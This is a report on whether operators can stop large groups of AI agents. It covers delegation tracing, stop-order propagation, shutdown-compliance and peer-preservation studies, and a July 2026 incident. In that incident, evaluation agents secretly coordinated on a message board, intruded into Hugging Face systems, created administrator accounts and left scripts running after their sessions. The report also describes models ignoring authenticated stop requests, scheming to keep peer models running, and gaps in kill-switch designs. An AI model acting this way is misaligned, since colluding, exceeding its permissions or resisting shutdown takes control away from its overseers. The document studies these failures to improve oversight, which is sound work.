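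A registry is a list where outsiders can look up an agent. In 2026, China's internet regulator called for a central platform that would show an agent's developer, how it is deployed and what it can do. Chinese standards bodies are also working on identifiers for individual running instances. With a registry of products alone, the payment provider could find out whom to contact about a misbehaving agent, but not which of the shop's 84 subagents sent the request or what started it. Even an instance identifier doesn't show the chain of agents behind a request unless the system also records each agent's parent.

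Some agents also have no one to issue them identifiers. Reid and colleagues note that companies can issue identifiers to agents on their own platforms, but nobody does this for agents that people host themselves. They compare this to website security before Let's Encrypt, a free service that made certificates nearly universal.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025 and found that few identified themselves reliably. Seven published stable identifiers and network addresses that websites could check. Six used browser identifiers resembling Chrome's, which made their traffic look like a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

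### Whether ordinary logging already solves this

For explicit spawn calls within one company, tracing is mostly a matter of software logging, which the industry worked out long ago. The software that starts the subagent already has the parent's identity, the instructions and the model version, and it can easily save them. Operating systems similarly keep track of each process and its parent, and large websites attach an identifier to each request and copy it to every service that handles the request. Reid and colleagues say that mature standards already exist for linking agents to accountable people.

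Delegated work is harder to trace when it outlives the process that started it. When a process on Linux exits, the system assigns any surviving children a new parent, often the first process that ran when the machine started. The list of running processes then no longer shows where those children came from. An engineer can preserve this information by logging the original parent at launch, but only if the logging is set up beforehand.

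Tracing is harder to set up in advance for agents than for ordinary services. In a conventional system, engineers write the code that connects services, so they know where to add logging. An agent with shell access can write and run a new script mid-task, and the script will pass on the request's identifier only if the agent includes it or the surrounding software forces it to. Full records also create a security risk. Casper and Mindermann note that logs can contain sensitive inputs, which makes them targets for attackers, so the shop may not want to keep every instruction that mentions a customer's refund.

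Even where tracing technology exists, companies may not use it. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents provided detailed traces of their actions and another six showed only summarised reasoning. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a limit. The researchers did not test the products, and companies may keep internal logs that they don't document, so tracing may be better than these figures suggest. But a customer who has to stop a job can't use a log that only the vendor sees. Casper and Mindermann make the operator of the orchestration layer responsible for keeping records consistent across agents and companies, but that operator may be neither the customer nor the company whose agent caused the problem.

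A company could check whether tracing is solved in its own systems. Reid and colleagues suggest sampling finished workflows, asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened and counting the hand-offs the reviewers miss. To test tracing for shutdown, the sample should include a scheduled script, a task passed through a shared file and an agent at another company. If reviewers can find all of these from the records alone, and quickly enough to act on a live job, the engineer's reply is correct for that company.

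## What a stop order has to reach

After finding what is working on the payment job, the operator has to halt all of it. Halting 83 of the 84 subagents is not enough if the last one is still issuing refunds. The stop order also has to cover agents that start while the others are stopping and jobs that are dormant when it goes out.

### A condition for the whole system

To define system-wide shutdownability precisely, draw an arrow from one agent to another whenever the first started the second or handed work to it. Scripts and scheduled jobs count as agents here if they continue the task, and an arrow stays in place after the agents at its ends have finished. Let $R(u)$ be the root agent plus everything the arrows lead to from it by time $u$. If an authorised person issues a stop order at time 0, the system is shutdownable within time $t$ if

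$$\text{for every } u \ge t, \text{ no member of } R(u) \text{ works on the task at time } u$$

$R(u)$ can grow after the order, so it includes a subagent that starts thirty seconds later. The condition also applies at every moment after the deadline. If all activity has stopped after ten minutes but the ledger job runs at 2 a.m., the system has failed to meet the condition. Because hand-offs count as well as starts, $R(u)$ includes the persistent agent that found the note about failed refunds in the project folder. It also includes the payment provider's support agent, which the shop has no power to halt, so a system that hands work to other companies can rarely guarantee the condition by itself.

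Some agents work for more than one person. Suppose the persistent agent reads error reports for the support team and also retries refunds for the developer. A stop order on the payment job should end the retries but not the reading. Zhu and Wang (2026) address this problem with their definition in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. They start from one grant of authority, such as the developer's permission, and ask whether anything can still take effect because of it. After the operator withdraws the grant, a shared agent may continue only if it has another current permission that does not depend on the withdrawn one.

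An agent could satisfy this definition and still keep running after the order, as long as other systems blocked every protected action it tried. That would be good enough for an operator worried about refunds, but not for one worried about the computing bill or about actions that nobody thought to protect.

Zhu and Wang also show how a system can look stopped when it isn't. Before the shutdown, an agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then cancels the task and receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's login, and sees its process exit. But the message is already in the queue, so a remote worker can still complete the reservation. Timers, automatic retries and prepared transactions can outlast a stop in the same way.

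Checking every service separately does not solve this either. One service can truthfully report that it has nothing waiting to go out just before it sends a message, and the recipient can truthfully report that it has received nothing just before the message arrives. Zhu and Wang therefore require the services to account for every message between them, and their protocol gives one of three verdicts: stopped, not stopped, or unknown. If a service doesn't answer, the verdict stays unknown, however long the operator waits. This is a sensible rule for operators in general, because it is easy to assume that a silent subagent has stopped.

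Their guarantee depends on a complete list of the services that the work can reach, which is hard to compile when an agent has shell access. They tested the protocol on 17 small scripted cases without real outside providers, so the results support its logic more than its practicality. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) found the problem in six widely used agent frameworks, where work could still take effect after the framework had acknowledged a cancellation.

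### Obedient parts, unstoppable whole

A system can fail the condition even if every agent in it is shutdownable. The stop order may never reach a subagent that would have obeyed it. Even if the order reaches every agent, a supervisor program designed to recover from crashes may restart a subagent that has stopped. If the supervisor checks every ten seconds, it could keep restarting the subagent within seconds of each stop, however many stop orders the subagent obeys. The supervisor may be a few lines of ordinary code that don't use a model, so testing whether models are willing to stop would not reveal the problem.

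Conversely, an operator can stop the whole system even if one subagent would ignore any stop order, as long as all that subagent's computing runs on a server the operator can turn off. Withdrawing credentials can have much the same effect. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal and technical "kill switch" that invalidates every credential derived from the one an operator revokes, including those of subagents further down the chain. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a design for a monitor that checks agents' actions, also extends revocation to descendants, because otherwise workers could keep running after their orchestrator was cancelled.

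This approach covers only what depends on the server or the credential. *Law at the Speed of AI* concedes that revocation doesn't reach a copy that an agent makes outside the chain of delegation. Participating businesses would refuse to deal with such a copy, but it could keep operating elsewhere.

Testing agents one at a time cannot establish whether an operator can stop the whole system. Even if every agent shuts down when ordered to, the order has to reach all of them within the time limit, and nothing may restart an agent or start a new one afterwards. Both requirements depend mostly on the software surrounding the agents.

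### The race between stopping and spawning

Agents may go on starting subagents while a stop order spreads. Suppose each running agent starts $s$ new ones a minute on average, and the stopping process halts a fraction of the running agents at rate $k$ a minute. The number running, $N$, then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = (s - k)N$$

Starting from 84 agents, this gives $N(t) = 84e^{(s-k)t}$. If $k$ is larger than $s$, the number of agents falls below one after $\ln 84/(k - s)$ minutes. As an invented example, let $s$ be 0.2, so that each agent starts another every five minutes, and let $k$ be 0.5, so that an agent runs for two more minutes on average after the order. The number then falls below one after about 15 minutes, or about 9 minutes if the operator blocks spawning first, which makes $s$ zero.

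An average below one doesn't mean that every agent has stopped. If agents start and stop at random with these rates, the operator has to wait longer to be reasonably sure:

| Situation | $s$ | $k$ | Average falls below one | 95% chance that all have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spawning blocked first | 0 | 0.5 | 9 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Spawning continues | 0.2 | 0.5 | 15 minutes | 23 minutes |
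| Spawning outpaces stopping | 0.6 | 0.5 | never | never |

In the last row, the number of agents doubles about every seven minutes and would reach roughly 34,000 after an hour. A real system would hit a limit on running agents long before that, but new agents could still replace the ones the operator halts, because each halt frees a place. A limit on the total number of agents a job may ever start would eventually stop these replacements.

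The equation also assumes that more agents stop each minute when more are running, as would happen if software sent the order to every agent at once. A person closing sessions by hand closes about the same number each minute, however many are running. With $s$ at 0.2, the 84 agents start almost 17 new ones in the first minute. Someone closing ten a minute would keep falling further behind, but would finish in under nine minutes if spawning were already off.

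Blocking new delegation first is therefore an easy improvement, and Zhu and Wang's protocol begins this way. It prevents anyone from issuing new permissions under the old grant, then closes off the individual services. Switching off a product's spawn function blocks some new delegation, but scripts that call a model directly would keep $s$ above zero. The equation also leaves out dormant jobs. The number of running agents could be zero all evening and go back to one when the ledger comparison starts.

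### Relying on agents to pass the order on

An operator can send the order to every agent directly or give it to the orchestrator and rely on each parent to pass it down. In the payment job, 21 agents have subagents: the orchestrator, its four subagents and the 16 below them. If each of the 21 has a 99% chance of passing the order to all its subagents, the chance that everyone receives it is $0.99^{21}$, or about 81%. If the orchestrator doesn't pass the order on, none of the 84 subagents receives it. Sending the order directly avoids these failures if the operator has a complete list of agents.

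Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) formally models an agent that has to pass on a stop order. The agent runs a car factory and can build a second assembly line controlled by a subagent. One kind of subagent stops production when the main agent sends a signal, and the other cannot process the signal. Holtman makes both kinds cost the same to build, because a small extra cost led the agent in the design by Soares and colleagues to leave out the stop function. Even so, the second line stops only if the main agent sends the signal after somebody presses the stop button.

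Game theory offers another reason to doubt that good behaviour in one agent carries over to a group. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an agent can act, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. It isn't certain whether the action would help or harm the person. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse, because the person will block a harmful action. If the person makes mistakes, an agent that is confident enough that the action would help prefers to act without asking.

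Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, calculate how confident it has to be. Suppose the agent's beliefs about the value of its action follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $\beta$ measure how error-prone the person is. The agent waits if

$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

When $\sigma$ and $\beta$ both equal 1, the agent waits if $\mu$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, acts if $\mu$ is higher, and switches itself off if $\mu$ is lower.

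Now consider two agents, such as the checkout and refunds subagents, each deciding whether to put its new code live. If the value of both changes is the sum of their separate values, two agents that would each wait alone will also wait together, and the same holds for any number of agents. But suppose that going live together adds a bonus of 0.15. An agent that values its own change at 0.4 would wait if it were alone. If it expects the other agent to go live, its change is worth 0.55, which is over the threshold, so it goes live too. Agrawal and colleagues show that even slight departures from simple addition can break the result in this way.

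The example is plausible, because parts of a software project are often worth more together. But the model covers two agents that decide simultaneously, without hierarchy or communication, and an orchestrated system has both. Agrawal and colleagues say it is unclear whether the problem grows or shrinks with more agents. The model also concerns agents that choose whether to ask a person before acting, so it applies better to an approval step than to a stop order that has already arrived. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, earlier studied agents that can always ask a person for supervision, but only in two-player games.

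### Agents that receive a stop order

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the recent experiments on stop orders. It inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents at work and recorded what a model did next. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. The experiment tested seven models with six wordings of the request at ten positions in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from the authorised operator.

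Overall, models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. In a smaller set of runs on the two benchmarks, the researchers removed the signature check and sent the request as plain text. They also planted fake stop requests in files that the agents read, where the right response was to ignore them. These are the results for Terminal-Bench:

| Model | Ignored a genuine stop, with signature check | Ignored a genuine stop, without check | Obeyed a fake stop |
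|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The results without the check are more worrying for orchestrated systems. A subagent that hears about a stop order from its parent usually has no proof that a person issued it. Claude Code labels messages from other agents as carrying no authority from the user. This protects well against a rogue agent but could also make a subagent doubt a genuine order. A signed stop order that parents forward unchanged would help with both problems.

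A valid signature doesn't guarantee that a model will stop, though. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. Models gave reasons such as the task coming first or being nearly finished. A subagent does only a small part of a job, so it may be close to finishing more often than an agent doing the whole job, but the experiment didn't test this.

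Biyani and colleagues measured only how models replied to a request to stop. In the benchmark tests, they blocked any commands the models proposed, so a reply agreeing to stop did not prove that a process would have ended. They also didn't test whether an agent would try to avoid receiving a request, or whether an orchestrator would pass it on. The second question matters most for stopping subagents, and the other experiments on stop orders didn't test it either.

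Where the order appears may also matter. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, sent agents a halt signal mid-task. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of 40 runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time. The OpenAI models acknowledged the signal in all 20 runs where it arrived as part of the prompt, and in none of the 20 where it appeared inside a tool's output. These are old models, and nobody had trained them on this signal, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. But a subagent's messages often arrive among tool outputs, so an operator should test that route separately.

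The earlier experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which used maths problems and a shutdown warning, found much higher rates of resistance. Thorstad cautions that it is a single study of a single task, in which continuing did no significant harm. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), the follow-up that eliminated the resistance, measured how wording affected compliance. At first, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in only 7% of 1,000 runs. An advance warning that it must allow the shutdown raised this to 84%. The rate reached 100% once the instructions said that shutdown took priority over everything else and explained how to comply, and it stayed at 100% when the researchers told the model that a newer one would replace it.

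Google DeepMind concluded that the models were confused about priorities, but did not claim that clearer instructions would work everywhere. One reader replied that the models might still see shutdown as an obstacle and simply give explicit instructions more weight. One of the researchers answered that a wish to finish the task is enough to explain the results. The distinction matters little for stopping a group of subagents, because the group may be hard to stop if each agent wants to finish its own task, even if none cares about its own survival. Telling every subagent in its instructions that stop orders take priority requires little effort, and these results suggest that it would help.

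### Agents that have to stop other agents

An orchestrator may have to stop other agents as well as itself, and two studies from ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, suggest that models treat stopping other agents differently from stopping themselves. Potter, Crispino and colleagues, in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave a model a routine job at a fictional company, such as assessing another model's work. Doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. The instructions never told the model to protect the other one, but documents described how the two had worked together before. All eight models tested sometimes acted to keep the other model running, at rates of up to 99%.

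The rates depended on the model and on its history with the peer. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash interfered in 99.7% of trials in one test when its past dealings with the peer had been good. Models protected uncooperative peers too, but less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the job openly, so the operator would at least know that something was wrong. The presence of a peer also affected how models responded to their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro resisted it in 31% of trials on average when it knew of a peer, and in 1% when it did not.

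Yang tested this second effect in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*. Four models faced decisions about their own shutdown, first with no mention of a peer and then with one, and about a peer's shutdown. When a peer was involved, GPT-4o's rate of resisting its own shutdown rose from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 2% to 83%. The effect was not universal, since Yang describes one of the three patterns of behaviour among the four models as full compliance.

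One objection is that artificial prompts produce such results. Kahn reports that a Google DeepMind study from March 2026 traced much of the earlier scheming by models to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Without that language, which companies almost never use, the behaviour nearly disappeared. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, replied that her team's prompts contained no such language. Her team also ran some of the scenarios in two agent programs that companies use, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still interfered often.

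Song's reply answers the point about emphasis, but the scenarios remain artificial in other ways. The situations are still invented, even when they run in a real program, and a model may be playing the part that the documents suggest. Song says that her team does not know why the behaviour occurs, and role-play is among the explanations it considers. Biyani and colleagues checked how artificial their own tests looked by asking two other models how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. With the shutdown request included, the benchmark transcripts scored about 0.95 or higher. Those from real developers' sessions scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same models gave transcripts from real use. The low rates on SWE-chat are therefore better evidence about everyday behaviour than the very high rates from the fictional company, although the SWE-chat tests don't involve peers.

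The peers in these studies also differ from subagents. Some scenarios threatened to delete a model's weights, whereas stopping a subagent ends one session and leaves the model intact. An orchestrator could reasonably treat the loss of a session as trivial. But the subagents are doing the orchestrator's own work, which gives it a reason to keep them running that the models in the experiments lacked. A direct test would give an orchestrator several working subagents, order it to halt the whole job, and count how many it tells to stop.

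### From one agent to 84

If each of the 84 subagents has a 1% chance of resisting a stop order, independently of the others, the chance that at least one resists is

$$1 - 0.99^{84} \approx 57\%$$

If each agent fails to stop 0.3% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on Terminal-Bench, the chance that at least one agent in the system fails is 22%. At 3.6%, the average across the seven models there, the chance is 95%. Keeping it below 1% would require a failure rate of about one in 8,400 per agent. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 25,000 independent tests without a failure. Biyani and colleagues ran the largest current experiment, with 9,000 tests per model, but many of those shared a recording and so weren't independent. That isn't enough to certify a model for a system of this size.

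Copies of one model are not independent, because they have the same weights and so tend to make similar decisions when given similar inputs. Subagents of one orchestrator also receive instructions in much the same style, and a broadcast stop order reaches them all in the same words. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) treats it as established that agents sharing a base model may fail together. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that the classical results for systems that combine several agents' answers assume independent errors, while language-model agents often share training data and make the same mistakes.

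The shutdown experiments suggest that the wording of a stop request could cause many copies of an agent to fail together. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 6.1% of requests overall but with 18.2% of those that just told it to stop now. Kimi failed to comply with 1.8% overall and with 7.4% of those that cited an emergency elsewhere in the company. An operator who chose the wrong wording would raise the risk for every copy at once.

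An average resistance rate of 1% can mean very different outcomes. In the middle row of the next table, one stop order in ten is worded badly, and each agent has a 10% chance of resisting it, while the other nine orders meet no resistance. In the last row, one order in a hundred makes every agent resist.

| How resistance is spread | Chance that at least one of 84 resists | Average number resisting when any do |
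|---|---|---|
| Independent | 57% | 1.5 |
| One order in ten is badly worded | 10% | 8.4 |
| All copies decide alike | 1% | 84 |

Correlation makes a complete stop more likely, but it makes the failures much worse. An operator can deal with one or two agents that resist by hand, but dealing with 84 that way is harder. Running the subagents on several models would make it less likely that they all resist, but more likely that at least one does.

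The 1% resistance rate may also be wrong for agents in a group. Developers usually measure it on an agent working alone, as GPT-4o was when it resisted 1% of the time in Yang's experiment. If knowing about other agents raises the rate to near 43%, at least one of 84 agents will almost certainly resist, unless their behavior is extremely strongly correlated.

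## How long it took to stop real groups of agents

Experiments with stop orders begin when the order arrives, but in a real incident people first have to notice the problem, decide that it justifies a stop and find out what is running. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations left their test environment and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had investigated the same evaluation on 27 June and let it continue. They ended it on 19 and 20 July but did not find the last running version of the models involved until 29 July.

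### Delegation among agents meant to work alone

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and no sanctioned way to contact the others. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages. Between 8 and 13 July, these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face. Two METR staff members carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

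OpenAI had started every run separately, so there was no top-level agent. Early on, though, at least one outsider pictured an orchestrator with subagents. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quoted a question about whether "the top-level agent" had known about the hacking.

A hierarchy developed anyway. One agent set up the main message board after concluding that its task was impossible. About ten hours later, a new run with the same task and a much larger remaining budget joined the board. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its research. This designated successor became a leading coordinator. While it was active, it sent about 10% of work assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. METR sampled 30 runs at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. The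 sample is small, so the true share could be from about 17% to 48%, or roughly 200 to 575 of the 1,200 agents.

None of these agents had started another, so investigators could follow the delegation only because the agents wrote it down, mostly under consistent names.

The agents were also willing to let their own runs end. Some that had little budget left agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Others set up scripts to message the board after their runs had ended, when the automatic scorer checked their work. Some scripts ran too early, but a few eventually worked. This resembles Armstrong's worry about agents that accept their own shutdown while their work continues elsewhere. However, these agents were planning for the end of a budget and were trying to pass their tasks. Nobody had told them that a stop order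 was coming, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence of how agents would respond to one.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI suggests that the habit came from training. The company trains its models to use an official collaboration tool that lets a model start a few subagents and exchange information with them. OpenAI believes that the models generalised from this, and that later training rewarded them for collaborating through improvised channels even when the tool was off. If that is right, training models for orchestration taught them to delegate where nobody wanted them to. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so OpenAI is the only source for this explanation.

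### When the coordinators stopped

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. They included all eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the most important coordinators of the Hugging Face intrusion. METR doesn't know why they stopped, but thinks an outside process probably killed them.

This is the closest thing to a real test of switching off the orchestrators and leaving the other agents running. Activity on the board fell sharply, but the remaining agents carried on. On 13 July another agent was coordinating much of the remaining activity, and a later group of agents found the board and adopted some of its conventions. We can't tell how much of the drop came from losing the coordinators, because many ordinary agents stopped at the same time and the intrusion had failed to produce what the agents were looking for.

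Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. This was enough to protect Hugging Face, but the agents were still running on OpenAI's servers. Some agents noticed that their logins had stopped working. One reported this on the board, and another decided to wait for the service to recover. The copy of the board that OpenAI saved on 20 July contains entries dated as late as 19 July.

The agents had their own stop signals for managing shared resources, such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, but these worked unevenly. One agent announced a countdown and waited for objections before it replaced a missing file that belonged to another agent. A different agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto on a riskier plan, received none and went ahead. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 agents had posted signing keys by the end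 of 13 July. Even then, METR found an agent that acted on a signed message without checking the signature. An operator who relied on agents like these to pass on a stop order could expect them to be careful in some cases and hasty in others.

### From the first warning to the last checkpoint

The only account of how OpenAI stopped the agents is its own, because METR's investigation did not cover the company's response. OpenAI gives these dates, where a checkpoint is a saved version of a model from some point in its training:

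| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board |
| 27 June | After a security alert, on-call staff advised that the evaluation run did not need to stop |
| 5 to 7 July | An outage led to a second investigation, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A monitoring tool raised an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Responders began stopping runs |
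| 20 July | OpenAI had blocked all new launches of the evaluation |
| 23 July | Staff reported that all work using the model family had shut down |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped training and inference for the main research model and models derived from it |
| 29 July | Staff found and shut down one more checkpoint from the family |

On 27 June, the responders knew which evaluation was responsible and that its agents were using an improvised message board. They had most of the information they needed to stop it, but judged that a stop was unnecessary. In early July, OpenAI fixed the security faults that the second investigation had found and restarted the evaluations a day later. The incident response leaders had not yet understood why the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these early signals could have led to an earlier response. A faster off switch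 wouldn't have helped on either occasion, because nobody had decided to stop the evaluations permanently.

The alert on 19 July came at about five o'clock on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. At first, staff had no reason to connect it with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. OpenAI doesn't say how much of that time they spent understanding the alert and how much they spent carrying out the stop. The agents kept working in the meantime, and one completed its assigned challenge three minutes before responders began stopping runs.

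Stopping the runs did not remove everything the agents had made. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six groups of running containers that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. An agent had created one of those accounts on the afternoon of 19 July, and it still existed more than seven hours after the responders began stopping runs. On 19 July, agents in a separate run with a different model had reused material that the earlier agents left behind. Material left by a stopped group can therefore help later agents, even if none of it is running.

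The last delay came from an incomplete list of models. Six days after staff reported that the whole model family had shut down, they found another checkpoint still handling a little traffic. OpenAI was trying to shut down more than the agents that had reached Hugging Face, and it doesn't suggest that this checkpoint had anything to do with them. But OpenAI owned the models and ran the systems they worked on, and it still missed one. Most companies that run agents have less control than that. If OpenAI had been required to stop everything within four days, it would have believed it had succeeded while the checkpoint was still running.

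This makes the July incident imperfect evidence about orchestration. Without a lineage record, the group was harder to trace than a well-designed orchestrated system would be. But it was easier to stop in one respect, because all the agents belonged to one company's evaluation, and staff could end the whole evaluation without working out which agents had delegated to which. The longest delays came before anyone tried to stop the agents, and a single badly behaved agent could have caused the same delays.

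### The cost of working out what happened

Reconstructing the delegation took far more effort than ending it. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript.

Finding the right transcripts took several attempts. On the first two visits, METR worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which it had provided before. METR then traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This was a good result for a retrospective investigation, but an operator who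 needs to halt every agent would want a complete list on the first day.

A team of three couldn't read that much text, so METR gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, many of which managed nested subagents. The agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes missed for a while. One left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. About 5% of the agents under investigation also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR didn't catch the model lying, but can't rule out that some of its analysis was misleading. The finding that nine of 30 runs had received the coordinator's work deserves some caution for the same reason, and because the sample is small.

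Stopping the models also made them harder to study. METR could not question the main research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was probably the right priority during an incident, but it means nobody outside OpenAI has tested how that model responds to a stop order.

### A faster alert in September

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped a training run in which an agent had got outside its permitted environment. The alert came after about 15 minutes, far sooner than in July, but stopping the run still took about 2.5 hours in total.

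OpenAI had announced a rule in August that should shorten this interval. For the most severe alerts, its monitoring system pages staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company was also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if the paged staff don't respond. If the rule applied to the September alert, staff took several times longer than it allows. But the alert may not have been severe enough, or staff may have paused part of the work earlier.

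The new rule is sensible because it requires staff to pause an evaluation unless they can show that it is safe. On 27 June, staff could let the evaluation continue because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. The rule will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but pausing an evaluation for an afternoon does much less harm than what happened in July.

OpenAI also says its current monitoring, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI's claim is plausible, but the alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach and didn't lead to a stop.

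### Control Room

OpenAI announced Control Room on 9 November 2026, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. This central service tracks jobs on OpenAI's research systems and can cut them off from their models. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests an identifier from Control Room. Every job that involves agents must also have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the job is safe to run. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends its identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and rejects the request if a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job.

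OpenAI promises in *Control Room* that output will halt within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The delay comes from a cache that stores authorisations to handle the volume of requests, so an earlier authorisation can remain in use briefly after the stop. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse every request. This is the safer default, but one fault could halt research across the company, and researchers with urgent work may start asking for exceptions.

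OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because its research code is scattered across many teams and changes often, while the engines are few and uniform. This solves several of the problems with sending stop orders to a group of agents, because no agent has to receive the order, accept it as genuine or pass it on. If the shop's 84 subagents all ran under one job identifier, a single entry in Control Room would cut them all off from the model. If each subagent started another every five minutes on average, as in the earlier example, about ten new ones would appear during the 35 seconds. They would lose access too, provided they used the same identifier.

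According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), the job's own code keeps running after a Control Room stop and can still request model output, though the engine blocks those requests. Anything that doesn't need a model could therefore continue, including a shell command or the nightly ledger comparison. In July, the containers and administrator accounts the agents had created would also have remained, and staff would still have had to find them.

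It is also unclear how well one identifier per job would suit a group like the one in July, whose agents came from several large experiments. If each experiment had its own identifier, a few entries would have stopped the whole group, but also tens of thousands of runs that never joined the board. OpenAI could easily accept that for an evaluation, which it can run again, but a company whose agents were processing payments might hesitate. If every run had its own identifier, staff would have needed the list of participants that METR took three visits to assemble. In August, OpenAI said it was developing tools to halt work by type of agent or evaluation, which would avoid having to choose between the two.

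Control Room covers research, while OpenAI serves its customers through separate systems. Raj reports that these are more centralised and that OpenAI can already take down a model on them when it has to. Neither arrangement would help the shop's developer much, because someone who wants to halt one job can't use OpenAI's internal controls and wouldn't want the company to withdraw the model from everybody.

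OpenAI has published no independent test of Control Room. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has given no figures for how often it has used the system or how many stops followed false alerts. A useful test would measure the delay under heavy traffic and check that every research job goes through the service. It should also check that agents can't interfere with Control Room, since the agents in July gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's other internal systems.

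Even without such a test, the design gives good reason to think that a large group of agents need not be hard to halt. The agents in July had spread to outside systems, but they still depended on models running on OpenAI's servers for each new decision. OpenAI could have blocked all further decisions at those servers, without the agents' cooperation. This works only while one organisation controls the models that all the agents use. A company that buys models from three providers would have to send a shutdown order to at least three places, and one that lets agents run their own copies of an open-weight model (a model whose weights anyone can download) may not know how many copies there are.

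### Practising a stop

The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives an instruction, so they don't include the time staff take to decide. If staff spent most of the five and a half hours on 19 July deciding, the stop would have been slow even at that speed. Companies can practise making these decisions in advance.

In a blog post on AI kill switches, Goryachev argues that a shutdown plan becomes a real control only when a company can name who may stop an agent outside business hours and the date when somebody last tried the whole procedure. Goryachev's impression is that most organisations that use agents have a policy but can't give a date. The point about business hours fits OpenAI's experience, since the alert on 27 June came on a Saturday and those on 5 and 19 July came on Sundays.

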